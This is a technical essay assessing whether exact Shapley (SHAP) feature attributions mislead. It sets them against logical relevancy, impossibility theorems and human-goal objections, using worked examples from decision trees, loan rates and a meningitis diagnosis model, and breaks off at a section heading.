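Huang and Marques-Silva enumerated every Boolean function of four variables to find out how often exact scores conflict with relevancy. The 65,536 functions have 16 inputs each, which makes 1,048,576 instances. For every instance, they identified the relevant features and computed the exact scores, assuming uniformly distributed inputs. They ranked features by the absolute values of their scores.

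| Conflict | Functions with at least one such instance | Share of functions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 while an irrelevant one does not | 2,592 | 3.96% |

The 99.67 per cent is the least worrying figure, because even the simplest models count towards it. Take x₁ AND x₂ at the instance (0, 1). The model returns 0 because x₁ = 0, so x₂ is irrelevant. The exact Shapley values are −3/8 for x₁ and 1/8 for x₂. The score for x₂ is not zero because learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2 when x₁ is unknown. These scores would harm few users. Huang and Marques-Silva themselves concede that a non-zero score for an irrelevant feature could be acceptable if it ranked last.

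A wrong ranking is more serious, but a function counts towards the 61.72 per cent if the ranking fails at just one of its 16 inputs. The ranking fails in 105,184 instances, or 10.0 per cent. Relevant features get a score of 0 in at most 4.1 per cent of instances. These lower rates apply to someone who looks up the explanation of one prediction.

In more than 1,500 instances, every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one. One of the functions returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1, and also for five of the eight inputs with x₁ = 0. At the instance (0, 0, 0, 1) it returns 1, and the only minimal sufficient set is {x₂, x₃, x₄}, so x₁ is irrelevant. Yet x₁ scores −0.172, while the other features score 0.120 each. The negative sign makes sense, because x₁ = 1 would have guaranteed an output of 1, so learning that x₁ = 0 lowers the expected output. But a user who ranks features by absolute score would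 look first at x₁, which makes no difference to this prediction.

*Explainability is Not a Game* reports that none of these functions shows the complete reversal seen in the α tree, where every relevant feature scores 0 and every irrelevant feature has a nonzero score. The article's examples of this reversal are functions with more than two possible outputs.

### Trees and diagrams built from data

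An enumeration gives every function equal weight, and most Boolean functions look nothing like what a learning algorithm would produce. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore also tested the six decision trees they had used to compare SHAP with exact scores, and later added two published trees and five decision diagrams. A decision diagram is like a tree whose branches can merge again, and these diagrams test the features in a fixed order.

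One of the published trees diagnoses meningitis from nine features, including age, vomiting and neck stiffness. The other comes from a machine-learning textbook and classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. The table shows how often an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one.

| Model | Features | Instances | Ranking failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| corral tree | 6 | 64 | 25.0% |
| mux6 tree | 6 | 64 | 59.4% |
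| 3Of9 tree | 9 | 512 | 56.6% |
| xd6 tree | 9 | 512 | 56.3% |
| mof3710 tree | 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% |
| par5+5 tree | 10 | 1,024 | 32.3% |
| Meningitis tree | 9 | 768 | 19.7% |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 486 | 16.9% |
| Five decision diagrams | 6 to 8 | 66 to 200 each | 11.5% to 33.3% |

All but one of these rates are higher than the 10 per cent for four-variable functions, so the failures are not limited to strange functions that no algorithm would learn. But the rates vary widely, and several of the datasets encode artificial rules.

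Many users read only the top of a ranking, where the results are mixed. In the mux6, mof3710 and par5+5 trees, no failure put an irrelevant feature among the top two or three. In the xd6 tree, 45.7 per cent of instances had an irrelevant feature in the top three that outranked a relevant one. In one such instance, the top feature was relevant, but the next two were irrelevant and outranked six relevant features.

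The meningitis tree shows what a failure might look like to a doctor. For one patient over the age of five, the minimal sufficient sets are {age, zone} and {age, vomiting}, where zone records whether the patient lives in a rural, peri-urban or urban area. The exact scores are 0.357 for age and 0.045 each for zone and vomiting. Petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, are irrelevant because they are in neither set, yet their absence scores −0.143, more than three times the size of the score for zone or vomiting.

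Elsewhere in the same tree, the presence of petechiae alone guarantees the diagnosis that this patient received, so their absence counts as evidence against it until the other facts determine the outcome. A doctor would be right to read −0.143 as evidence against the diagnosis, but wrong to read it as a sign that this prediction depends on petechiae.

For two of the 768 inputs, the tree also gives a score of 0 to a relevant feature, zone, which belongs to a minimal sufficient set with age, seizures and headache. A relevant feature can therefore score exactly 0 in a model built for a practical purpose, though this happened for very few inputs here and for none in the six benchmark trees.

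### Does the problem disappear in larger models?

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows how to build Boolean functions of any size that have the same conflicts, so these failures are not limited to models with a handful of features.

One construction combines two copies of the same Boolean function, each with its own features, and adds a switch, a feature that selects which copy's output the model returns. If both copies have the same input values and return 1, the switch's Shapley value is 0, because the copies are interchangeable and the changes in expected output from learning the switch's position cancel out. But the switch is relevant, because fixing its position and the selected copy's features guarantees the output, while fixing those features alone does not.

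Another recipe uses a gate feature. The model returns 1 if the gate is 1 and exactly one of the other features is 0, and returns 0 otherwise. When every feature is 1, the model returns 0, and changing the gate would not change that, so the gate is irrelevant. But the model can return 1 only if the gate is 1, so learning that the gate is 1 raises the expected output while the other features are unknown. With four features, the gate's Shapley value is 0.17 and each other feature's is −0.12. The recipe works for any larger number of features, and the gate always has the largest score.

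These proofs show that the conflicts occur at every size, but not how often. For ten features, the paper's lower bound guarantees about 10⁷⁴ functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, out of about 10³⁰⁸ Boolean functions. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds fairly loose, so the true share could be far higher. The bounds are compatible with conflicts being either common or vanishingly rare in large models.

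### Do the results depend on treating labels as numbers?

With α = 1, the α tree outputs −5, 1 or 3. If these numbers are only names for three classes, such as "refuse", "refer" and "approve", averaging them makes no sense, and choosing different numbers would change the scores. sSHAP avoids this problem by replacing the model with a 0-or-1 function, which here returns 1 when x₁ = 1 and 0 otherwise. This gives x₁ a score of 1/2 and x₂ a score of 0, which removes the conflict.

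The objection is strong against examples with several unordered classes. It does not affect the Boolean enumeration, because the average of a 0-or-1 output is the probability of a 1, and swapping the two labels reverses the sign of every score without changing its size. The objection also does not affect the student example, where the outputs are numbers of activities.

It also does not apply to regression, where the output is already a quantity. With α = 1/4, the α tree is a regression model, but it has only three possible outputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* therefore constructs a model with two real-valued features between −1/2 and 3/2. The model returns x₁ if x₁ is at least 1/2. Otherwise it returns x₂ − 2 if x₂ is below 1/2, and x₂ + 1 if not. At (1, 1), the coalition values are 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 1, the same as in the α tree with α = 1/2. The relevant x₁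 again scores 0, and the irrelevant x₂ scores 1/2. For real-valued outputs, the logical test counts two outputs as the same if they differ by less than a small tolerance, here less than 1/4.

This model jumps abruptly at x₁ = 1/2, so the paper goes on to a model that is Lipschitz-continuous. Such a model has a fixed limit on how fast its output can change as its inputs change, a property that researchers use to make models robust against small manipulations. Both features are now uniform between 0 and 2. With α = 1/4, the paper's formula can be rewritten as x₁ plus a correction:

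| | x₁ ≤ 1 | x₁ ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | x₁ − 1 |
| x₂ ≥ 1 | 7(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) | (x₁ − 1)(2 − x₂) |

Every correction is 0 when x₁ = 1, so fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1. At (1, 1), the coalition values are again 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1, so the scores are 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂, as in the original tree. The paper also sketches how to smooth the remaining corners without changing these values, so that the model can be differentiated any number of times.

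Continuity therefore does not prevent the conflict, but it may limit its size. This model's output ranges from −7 to 3, so a false score of 1/4 is relatively small. At its steepest, the output changes by more than ten units for each unit of movement in the inputs. A smaller α makes the model less steep and reduces the false score.

In the Lipschitz example, x₁'s score of 0 is also less surprising than it looks, because x₁ is exactly at its average at this instance and would score 0 there even in a linear model. The non-zero score for x₂ is more surprising.

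### Do the results depend on uniform inputs?

All of these calculations treat every input as equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. In the α tree with α = 1/4, we can check how much this matters. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that x₁ and x₂ equal 1, with the features still independent. The exact scores at (1, 1) become

φ₁ = ½ (1 − p₁)(1 − 2p₂) and φ₂ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The decisive feature scores exactly 0 only if p₂ = 1/2 (or if x₁ is always 1, when both scores are 0). If p₂ = 0.6, the scores of the decisive and irrelevant features are in the ratio −1 to 4. The irrelevant feature ranks higher for every p₂ below 3/4, and above that the ranking is correct.

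A different distribution can thus fix the problem for this particular tree but not for the definition, because for any other value of p₂ below 1, one can choose new outputs for the tree that bring the zero back. The objection is stronger against the percentages. The 10 per cent for Boolean functions and the 19.7 per cent for the meningitis tree both depend on the uniform distribution, and we can't infer from them what the rates would be under a realistic one. If some inputs are impossible, the minimal sufficient sets can change too.

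Another way to avoid the averages is to use the baseline game. In the α tree with α = 1/4, the baseline (0, 1) gives scores of −1/2 and 0, which agree with relevancy. The baseline (0, 0) gives 1/2 and 1, so the irrelevant feature again outranks the decisive one. Huang and Marques-Silva report that baselines produced far more conflicts than the original definition in their initial experiments on Boolean classifiers, but they don't give figures.

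### From possible inputs to real predictions

The meningitis tree's 768 instances are all the possible combinations of values for its nine features, not 768 patients. A hospital would see some of these combinations every week and others never. The share of patients who would get a misleading ranking could therefore be far below 19.7 per cent if the failures fall mostly on rare combinations, or above it if they fall mostly on common ones.

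The decision diagrams are a little closer to practice because the instances were drawn from the datasets. One diagram was built from records of patients recovering from surgery, and the Shapley ranking of its features failed for 22 of 66 records. But the scores still assumed uniformly distributed inputs, and 66 records are too few to estimate a general failure rate.

A comparable test on the large models that banks and hospitals use would require exact scores and the relevant features, and each can be hard to compute. Both can feasibly be computed for decision trees. Exact scores are also easy to compute for deterministic, decomposable circuits, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for them, so no known method is fast in every case. The comparison of SHAP with nuSHAP by Létoffé and colleagues included larger models, such as a neural network that classifies handwritten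 digits, but both tools return only estimates for these models.

Huang and Marques-Silva reply that evidence from complex models is irrelevant, because "no sound theory can withstand a single counterexample". That is a good reply to a universal claim, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko made one when they wrote that any effect of the features on the output would be reflected in the contributions. If "effect" means relevance to the prediction, the α tree refutes their claim. But a bank can't learn from one counterexample how often its own applicants would get a misleading ranking. The proofs give no rates, and the other exact results cover only models with at most ten features.

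## Does a conflict with logical relevancy show that the definition is wrong?

A model with two features is enough to prove that exact SHAP scores can conflict with logical relevancy. But a conflict between two measures doesn't show which of them is at fault. To conclude that it is SHAP's definition, Marques-Silva, Huang and their co-authors rely on an argument with roughly these steps:

1. The purpose of a SHAP score is to measure how much a feature influenced one particular prediction.
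2. A feature influences a prediction only if it is relevant, meaning that it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction.
3. Some exact scores rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, or give relevant features 0.
4. The definition therefore fails at its purpose.

The exact calculations prove that Shapley scores can conflict with logical relevancy. It is less clear that the scores are meant to measure relevancy, or that a feature's influence is the same as its relevancy. The examples refute the common reading that a feature with a score of 0 contributed nothing. But the scores still divide up the difference between a prediction and the average output, which is what the formula does.

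The preprint of *Explainability is Not a Game* calls the scores misleading because their ranking disagrees with relevancy. This use of "misleading" doesn't require that anyone has been misled, so the argument depends mainly on the premise that only relevant features have influence. Marques-Silva (2023) states that premise in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*. If no feature-selection method (one that picks a set of features sufficient for the prediction) could pick a feature, "it should have no assigned feature importance". The paper introduces this claim with "Evidently" and does not follow it with an argument.

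*Explainability is Not a Game* gives three reasons for leaving irrelevant features out of an explanation. The first is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. The second is that without a demand for minimal sets, one could offer all the features as the explanation, which is never of interest. Both are good reasons to keep a rule short, but they don't establish how to score features when the task is to divide up a number. The third, more substantial reason is that an irrelevant feature can take any value without changing the prediction, as long as the features in a minimal sufficient set stay fixed. If those features change too, the irrelevant one may matter a great deal. The paper accepts this for its own example, where the irrelevant features determine which other class the model would predict, but says its focus is on explaining the class the model did predict.

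### Two questions about one interest rate

Suppose a bank lends at a flat 5 per cent to members of a savings scheme. Other borrowers pay 6 per cent if they have existing debts and 2 per cent if they don't. Half of all borrowers are in the scheme and half have debts, independently. A model reproduces these rates, and we want to explain its output for a borrower who is in the scheme and has debts. (This is the α tree with α = 1/2 and 4 added to every output, which leaves the scores unchanged.)

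| What we know about her | Expected rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5% |
| She is in the scheme | 5% |
| She has debts | 5.5% |
| Both | 5% |

She pays 5 per cent because she belongs to the scheme, and every member pays that rate regardless of their debts. How to divide the half-point difference between her rate and the average is a separate question, for which Shapley's formula gives 0 to the scheme and 0.5 to her debts.

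The scheme's score is 0 because two changes cancel. If we learn about the scheme first, the expected rate rises from 4.5 to 5. If we already know about her debts, learning about the scheme lowers it from 5.5 to 5. In the notation of the α tree, these changes are +α and −α.

The same result follows from the interaction between the two features. The scheme alone adds 0.5 to the expected rate and the debts alone add 1, but together they add only 0.5, so the interaction is −1, or −2α. The formula splits this evenly, subtracting 0.5 from each feature's credit, which leaves the scheme with 0 and the debts with 0.5.

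None of this breaks a Shapley axiom. The scheme scores 0, but it isn't a null player, because it changes the value of both coalitions it can join.

The same cancellation occurs in classifiers with only two possible outputs. Marques-Silva gives a function of four binary features in which, at the instance (0, 0, 1, 1), the relevant x₄ scores 0 and the irrelevant x₃ scores 0.083. Adding x₄ to the coalition {x₁} raises the expected output by 1/8, and adding x₄ to {x₂} lowers it by 1/8. Adding x₄ to {x₁, x₃} raises it by 1/4, and adding x₄ to {x₂, x₃} lowers it by 1/4. These four changes have equal weight, so they cancel, and adding x₄ to any other coalition changes nothing.

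If every input has some chance of occurring, a relevant feature of a yes-or-no classifier can score 0 only if its effects on different coalitions cancel out. A relevant feature belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Without the feature, that set no longer guarantees the prediction, so some inputs give the opposite answer and the expected output differs from the prediction. Adding the feature back removes the difference, so the feature changes the value of at least one coalition.

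### Reading the signs

If the scores divide a gap, their signs matter. In the four-feature gate model, which returns 0 at the instance, the irrelevant gate scores 0.17 and each relevant feature scores −0.12. The signs mean that the gate pushed the expected output up, towards 1, and the three relevant features pulled it down. Someone who reads the signs would therefore name the three relevant features as the reasons for the 0, while someone who ranks the features by absolute size would name the gate as the main reason.

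The preprint of *Explainability is Not a Game* rejects this defence because the irrelevant feature plays no part in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it. That is true, but the preprint's counts suggest that signs matter more than it acknowledges. Among four-variable functions, 105,184 instances have ranking failures. In only 11,776 of these does an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one of the same sign, so nearly nine-tenths of the ranking failures disappear if we only compare features that push the prediction in the same direction. The remaining failures are a problem even for a reader who pays attention to signs.

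### What the scores were supposed to show

Defenders can't simply say that the scores were only ever meant to divide the gap. Huang and Marques-Silva point to two claims that Štrumbelj and Kononenko made in 2010: a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0, and the contributions reflect any effect the features have on the output. Huang and Marques-Silva admit that "influence" and "effect" are never formally defined in the 2010 paper, but they argue that their examples disprove both claims if the words have their ordinary meanings.

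Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain the null-player axiom as the claim that a feature with no influence scores zero. If "no influence" means that the feature is a null player, the claim is true by definition of the Shapley value. The borrower's debts are not a null player, because learning about them changes the expected rate from 4.5 to 5.5 per cent. If "no influence" means that clearing the debts would leave her rate at 5 per cent, the claim is false, because the debts score 0.5. The example therefore refutes the claim only for someone who already takes influence to mean something close to relevancy.

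The claim that the contributions reflect every effect is harder to defend, because it fails even by the standards of the game. The scheme changes the value of every coalition it joins, but its score is 0 because the changes average out. The score reflects both changes in the sense that they went into the average, but the loan officer sees only that average, which would also be 0 if the scheme had changed nothing.

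Štrumbelj and Kononenko's own interpretation of a zero score is therefore unsafe. This is a fault in the definition, and that conclusion doesn't depend on minimal sufficient sets. Critics of SHAP could make this point without asking anyone to accept relevancy as the standard for every score.

### Adversarial examples

Huang and Marques-Silva also appeal to adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change a model's prediction while staying close to the original, as measured by the number of features changed. They prove that if an adversarial example changes an irrelevant feature, one can restore that feature's original value, perhaps along with others, and still have an adversarial example. They conclude that SHAP scores conflict with adversarial examples as well as with relevancy, because the scores can rank irrelevant features first.

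Adversarial examples are not separate evidence here, because they contain the same information as relevancy. Changing a set of features can alter the prediction exactly when fixing all the other features does not guarantee that prediction. The minimal sets that can change a prediction therefore determine the minimal sets that guarantee it, and vice versa. As a result, a score conflicts with adversarial examples if and only if it conflicts with relevancy.

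The match between relevancy and adversarial examples is also exact only because Huang and Marques-Silva place no limit on how many features an adversarial example may change. Researchers who study adversarial examples usually care about small changes. In the four-feature decision tree that illustrated relevancy, changing x₁ and x₃ together alters the prediction, but changing either one alone does not. If only one feature may change, neither appears in any adversarial example, although both are relevant. Even with a limit, an adversarial example would never need to change an irrelevant feature, so this part of their result still holds.

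The connection still shows what relevancy is useful for. If a refused applicant asks which facts would have to change to reverse the bank's decision, the relevant features are those that appear in at least one minimal answer. An attribution that gives most of the credit to an irrelevant feature is a poor guide for that applicant.

### The size and direction of a change

The borrower in the savings scheme shows that relevancy can be a poor guide too. The only minimal way to change her rate is to leave the scheme, which would raise it to 6 per cent. So her debts are irrelevant by the logical standard, and Marques-Silva calls irrelevant features "absolutely unimportant". But she presumably wants a lower rate, and she can get one, of 2 per cent, only if she clears her debts as well as leaving the scheme.

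The standard fails her because it asks only whether the output changes. For models that predict quantities, Létoffé and colleagues ignore changes no larger than a tolerance, δ. In the borrower's case, the choice of δ determines which features are relevant:

| Tolerance δ (percentage points) | Minimal sufficient sets | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | {scheme} | Scheme |
| At least 1 but less than 3 | {scheme}, {debts} | Both |
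| 3 or more | The empty set | None |

With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 6 per cent counts as the same as 5 per cent, so having debts guarantees the prediction just as well as being in the scheme. With a tolerance of 3 points, every borrower's rate counts as the same. The SHAP scores are 0 and 0.5 whatever the tolerance. So whether the 0.5 for her debts is a fault depends on which tolerance someone chooses. Any tolerance also treats a change just above it the same as one a hundred times larger.

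This objection doesn't apply to the Boolean examples, because a yes-or-no classifier has no tolerance to choose and its output can change in only one way.

### Improbable and impossible inputs

Relevancy also ignores how likely an input is. Suppose a model has twenty yes-or-no features and approves everyone with a high income, except when all nineteen other features equal 1. An applicant has a high income, and her other features are all 0. Because of the exception, her income alone doesn't quite guarantee approval, but her income together with any one other feature does. These nineteen pairs are the minimal sufficient sets, so all twenty features are relevant.

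If all inputs are equally likely, the exception applies to one in 524,288 high-income applicants. The exact SHAP score of income is almost 0.5, and each other feature scores about 0.00000005. These scores show what matters to this model better than the list of relevant features does. Logicians can single out income as necessary, meaning that it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, but that still gives only a few grades of importance. The published version of *Explainability is Not a Game* calls relevancy a "coarse-grained" way to characterise importance, although the preprint had called it "fine-grained".

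Some inputs are impossible, not just improbable. When discussing Anchors, a tool that reports a set of features meant to be sufficient for a prediction, Marques-Silva accepts that this could matter. Researchers had checked the tool's answers for boosted-tree models on five datasets, treating every combination of feature values as possible. The share of answers that did not guarantee the prediction ranged from 3.0 per cent on a lending dataset to 99.7 per cent on German credit data. Later work tried to infer which combinations were possible, and Anchors did better on average.

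Relevancy also depends on which inputs are considered. In the loan officer's example, district is irrelevant if all combinations of income and district count, because the model ignores it. If only the combinations in the bank's records count, living in the north guarantees approval, and district becomes relevant. The conditional and interventional games disagree about district for the same reason. Replacing SHAP scores with relevancy therefore doesn't settle which inputs an explanation should cover.

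In a 2026 talk, Marques-Silva described a version of relevancy that considers only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. His example has four features and seven sampled inputs. The model returns 1 for the instance being explained, (1,1,1,1), and 0 for four of the other inputs: (0,0,0,0), (0,0,1,0), (0,0,1,1) and (0,1,1,0). Moving from the instance to (0,0,1,1) changes x₁ and x₂, and moving to (0,1,1,0) changes x₁ and x₄. Moving to either of the other two inputs that return 0 changes x₁, x₂ and at least one more feature, so neither set of changes is minimal. Therefore x₁, x₂ and x₄ are relevant and x₃ is not.

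If we delete (0,1,1,0) from the sample, x₄ becomes irrelevant. Whether a feature is relevant can therefore depend on a single row, and that row has the same effect whether it describes one applicant or a thousand. Using a sample excludes invented inputs, but it doesn't give common inputs more weight than rare ones.

### Which minimal sets should count?

Huang and Marques-Silva defend relevancy as a standard by pointing to its origins in logic-based abduction, a formal account of reasoning from an observation to its explanation that researchers have studied since the 1990s. But that field has more than one definition of a good explanation. Some definitions accept only the explanations with the fewest elements, and others let users rank the possible explanations.

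Huang and Marques-Silva reply that a feature that is irrelevant by their definition stays irrelevant if only the smallest sets count. Their examples of irrelevant features with large scores would therefore still hold, but the examples of relevant features with a score of 0 might not, because a relevant feature may belong only to larger sets.

In the two meningitis tree cases where the relevant feature zone scored 0, petechiae alone guarantee the diagnosis, while zone appears only in a set of four features. If only the smallest set counts, zone is irrelevant and its score of 0 is correct. Petechiae also correctly have the highest score, 0.137. But age becomes irrelevant too, so its score of 0.117 is a new conflict. So even among logical standards, the choice affects which scores count as wrong.

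Logicians also disagree about whether minimal sufficient sets are a case of abduction, which Létoffé and colleagues call an "emergent controversy". Marques-Silva answered in the 2026 talk by writing the sets as an abduction problem, and suggested that it was time to stop splitting hairs. The dispute matters little for SHAP, because a concept's history in logic doesn't show whether it is the right standard for dividing credit.

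### Could another reading help a decision-maker?

Huang and Marques-Silva doubt that SHAP scores and relevancy are both legitimate measures of different things. A feature that determines the prediction can score 0 while an irrelevant one gets the highest score, and they say it would "mystify" them if the scores had any meaning that did not mislead decision-makers. This challenges SHAP's defenders to find such a meaning but doesn't prove that they can't.

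Dividing up a gap is one possible answer, and it has uses. Suppose the borrowers at one branch pay 0.3 points more than the bank's average. A manager can average each feature's score over those borrowers, and the averages will add up to 0.3. Minimal sufficient sets don't provide such a breakdown.

But the manager could easily misuse the breakdown. Debts get a score of 0.5 for every scheme member who has them, so the breakdown may attribute much of the branch's gap to debt. Yet if all those members cleared their debts, none of their rates would change. The scores correctly account for the gap but are a poor guide to reducing it, which gives Huang and Marques-Silva's doubt some force. Sheh, in *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, describes a SHAP score as an estimate of how much a value contributed to one output, and warns against a mismatch between what an application requires and what an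 explanation technique can do. That mismatch arises when the manager uses the breakdown to look for ways to lower rates.

Proofs about functions can't show how often people make such mistakes. The preprint of *Explainability is Not a Game* predicts that using these scores in high-risk fields will "inevitably cause human decision makers to assign importance to unimportant features". It supports this with counts of Boolean functions, not observations of decision-makers. Lundberg and Lee did test people, but they asked them to divide a total. Someone who accepts Shapley's division as fair may still conclude from a score of 0 that the feature didn't matter.

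A direct test would be to show people the borrower's scores, 0 for the scheme and 0.5 for her debts, and ask what rate she would pay if she cleared the debts. Anyone who subtracts 0.5 from her current rate will answer 4.5 per cent, but the correct answer is 5 per cent.

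## Do other arguments against the definition survive exact computation?

Even exact scores could mislead the borrower in the savings scheme about what she would gain by clearing her debts. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores can mislead in this way at any instance, unless we already know a good deal about the model. The proof does not use minimal sufficient sets, so it holds even if logical relevancy is the wrong standard.

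### Two models with the same score

Suppose a user sees the scores for one instance and wants to know how the prediction would respond if one feature changed a little. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a choice between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with income or that it falls. They ask whether any rule that uses only the scores can choose reliably. Their theorem has four conditions:

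- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, as the efficiency axiom requires.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- A rich enough class of models: the model could behave in either of the two ways near the instance and follow straight lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks built from ReLU units are flexible enough.
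- Background data that reach beyond the neighbourhood the user asks about. A single training row outside it is enough.

Under these conditions, no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule correctly classifies every falling model with a probability of at least 70 per cent, there is a rising model that it correctly classifies with a probability of at most 30 per cent. A weighted coin that gives the answer "falling" 70 per cent of the time does equally well.

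A model with one input shows how the proof works. An applicant earns 50 thousand a year. Half of the background rows have an income of 50 and half have an income of 90. Two models estimate the probability of repayment:

| Income (thousands) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both models average 0.40 over the background data, so income's score is exactly 0.10 in both. But a raise of 5 thousand would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B.

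In any model that adds up separate functions of its features, completeness and linearity require a feature's score to equal its function's value at the instance minus that function's average. Changing the function far from the instance can therefore change the score without changing the model's behaviour nearby. If model A returned 0.70 at an income of 90, the score for income would be −0.10, but the applicant would still gain from the raise. Bilodeau and colleagues use this method to combine any local behaviour with any score.

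The proof covers the interventional game, and the conditional game when features are independent. With correlated features, the conditional game can violate linearity by giving credit to a feature that the model does not use. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem for that case but have not proved one.

### From the worst case to ordinary models

A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so the theorem doesn't establish how often scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues looked for evidence on this in two ways.

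They first considered simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explained the prediction at x = 1. If the background inputs average 0 and their nth powers average between 1/2 and 1, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models, meaning it is positive where the output is falling or negative where it is rising. They omit the condition that the inputs average 0 when they state the result, but they use it in their proof.

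They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. The two tasks were to tell from the scores whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

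SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. So did Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the instance. On tabular data, simpler local methods, including LIME and the gradient (the slope of the output at the instance), sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

These experiments, unlike the theorem, used estimated scores. For the tables, Bilodeau and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with 100 background rows and 500 sampled coalitions, whereas ten features form 1,024 coalitions. For images, the software blocked out groups of pixels. Sampling error could therefore explain some of SHAP's poor results. Most of the tables have about ten features, so a rerun with exact scores would take little compute and would show how much sampling error contributed.

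### What the theorem leaves possible

A user who knows more about the model may be able to answer the question. In a linear model, for example, the user can tell the direction of a feature's effect from the sign of its score and whether the feature's value is above or below its average. A bank could also require its model never to lower an estimate when income rises. That would rule out model B, but the loan officer would then know the direction without any scores.

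The theorem also assumes the user has scores for only one instance. If the loan officer computes a second score at an income of 55, she gets 0.15 for model A and 0.05 for model B, so she can tell the models apart. But she could learn the same thing by comparing the two predictions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about a model by running it on the relevant inputs. One run shows what the model would output at an income of 55. Broader questions need more runs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing ten features by 5 per cent could move the output by more than 1 per cent, in a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of such cases, with no false alarms. That is about a fifth of the 102,400 runs needed for exact scores with ten features and 100 background rows. The number of runs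 grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this approach suits narrow questions.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows, in a different impossibility result, that one number per feature cannot represent even very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features. The paper overstates the difference between its simple functions and the "complex functions" of Bilodeau and colleagues, whose proof needs only a function made of a few straight lines.

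The theorem holds even when Shapley values are computed exactly. It counts against one use of the scores, not against the formula as a way of dividing credit, but people do use the scores in that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and others concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

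### Mathematical objections and human goals

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) had already argued that Shapley scores don't suit the purposes people use them for. They separate this argument from their mathematical objections about the games and the axioms.

One mathematical objection is that, in the conditional game, the scores depend on which features we choose to list as players. For the model A AND B at the instance (1, 1), with independent uniform inputs, A and B score 3/8 each. If we add a third player, C, which always equals B, the predictions stay the same. But by the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive, A's score rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each, which together is less than B had alone. If B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless stand-in for it, two auditors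 could give different accounts of the same model depending on whether they listed C.

The interventional game avoids this problem but evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates. Exact computation would not expose such a model, because the exact game uses the same artificial inputs.

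Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom, which is about adding games together. They argue that the sum of two games has little meaning for a model that isn't itself a sum. The Shapley value is unique only because of this axiom. Without it, we could satisfy the other axioms by giving null players 0 and dividing the total equally among everyone else. In the loan example, where income, debt and job scored −0.05, −0.25 and +0.05, each would get about −0.083.

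Their example is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average 0. Each feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. With x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the model returns 1 and each feature scores 0.5. Raising x₁ by 1 takes the output to 1.1, while raising x₂ by 1 takes it to 11. The equal scores are exact, but they are a poor guide to how the output would change if an input changed. They are still a reasonable division of credit, because returning either feature to its average of 0 would make the output 0.

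The objections about human goals would also still apply however much the software improved. People usually explain why one thing happened rather than another, but SHAP compares the prediction with the average prediction. If a model returns only 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, no applicant could receive an average of 0.8.

Merrick and Taly's remedy, in *The Explanation Game* (2019, not the 2025 paper of the same name), is to let the user choose the reference inputs. In their example, a model trained on Lending Club data gives a rejected applicant a 28 per cent chance of default. When she is compared with all applicants, her income and debt-to-income ratio both score 0.00. When she is compared only with accepted applicants, they score 0.02 and 0.03. The second comparison is closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know.

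Kumar and colleagues reply that even with a well-chosen reference, people can't tell from the scores what to do. The Shapley formula averages the effects of several changes, and changing one input alone to its reference value is only one of them. Kumar and colleagues also give an example with a single input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the model returns 2, and its average output is 0, so x gets a score of 2. Someone who took the positive score as advice to raise x would lower the output, because the output is highest at x = 1.

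Their last concern is people who use scores to judge a model. They cite a study by Kaur and others, in which many data scientists misunderstood the SHAP software's output but still relied on it when deciding whether a model was ready for use. They also cite a study by Weerts and others, which found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct. Participants in both studies worked with the software's output, so neither study isolates the effect of the definition. But more accurate scores would not correct a mistaken idea of what the scores mean.

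### Choosing which features to keep

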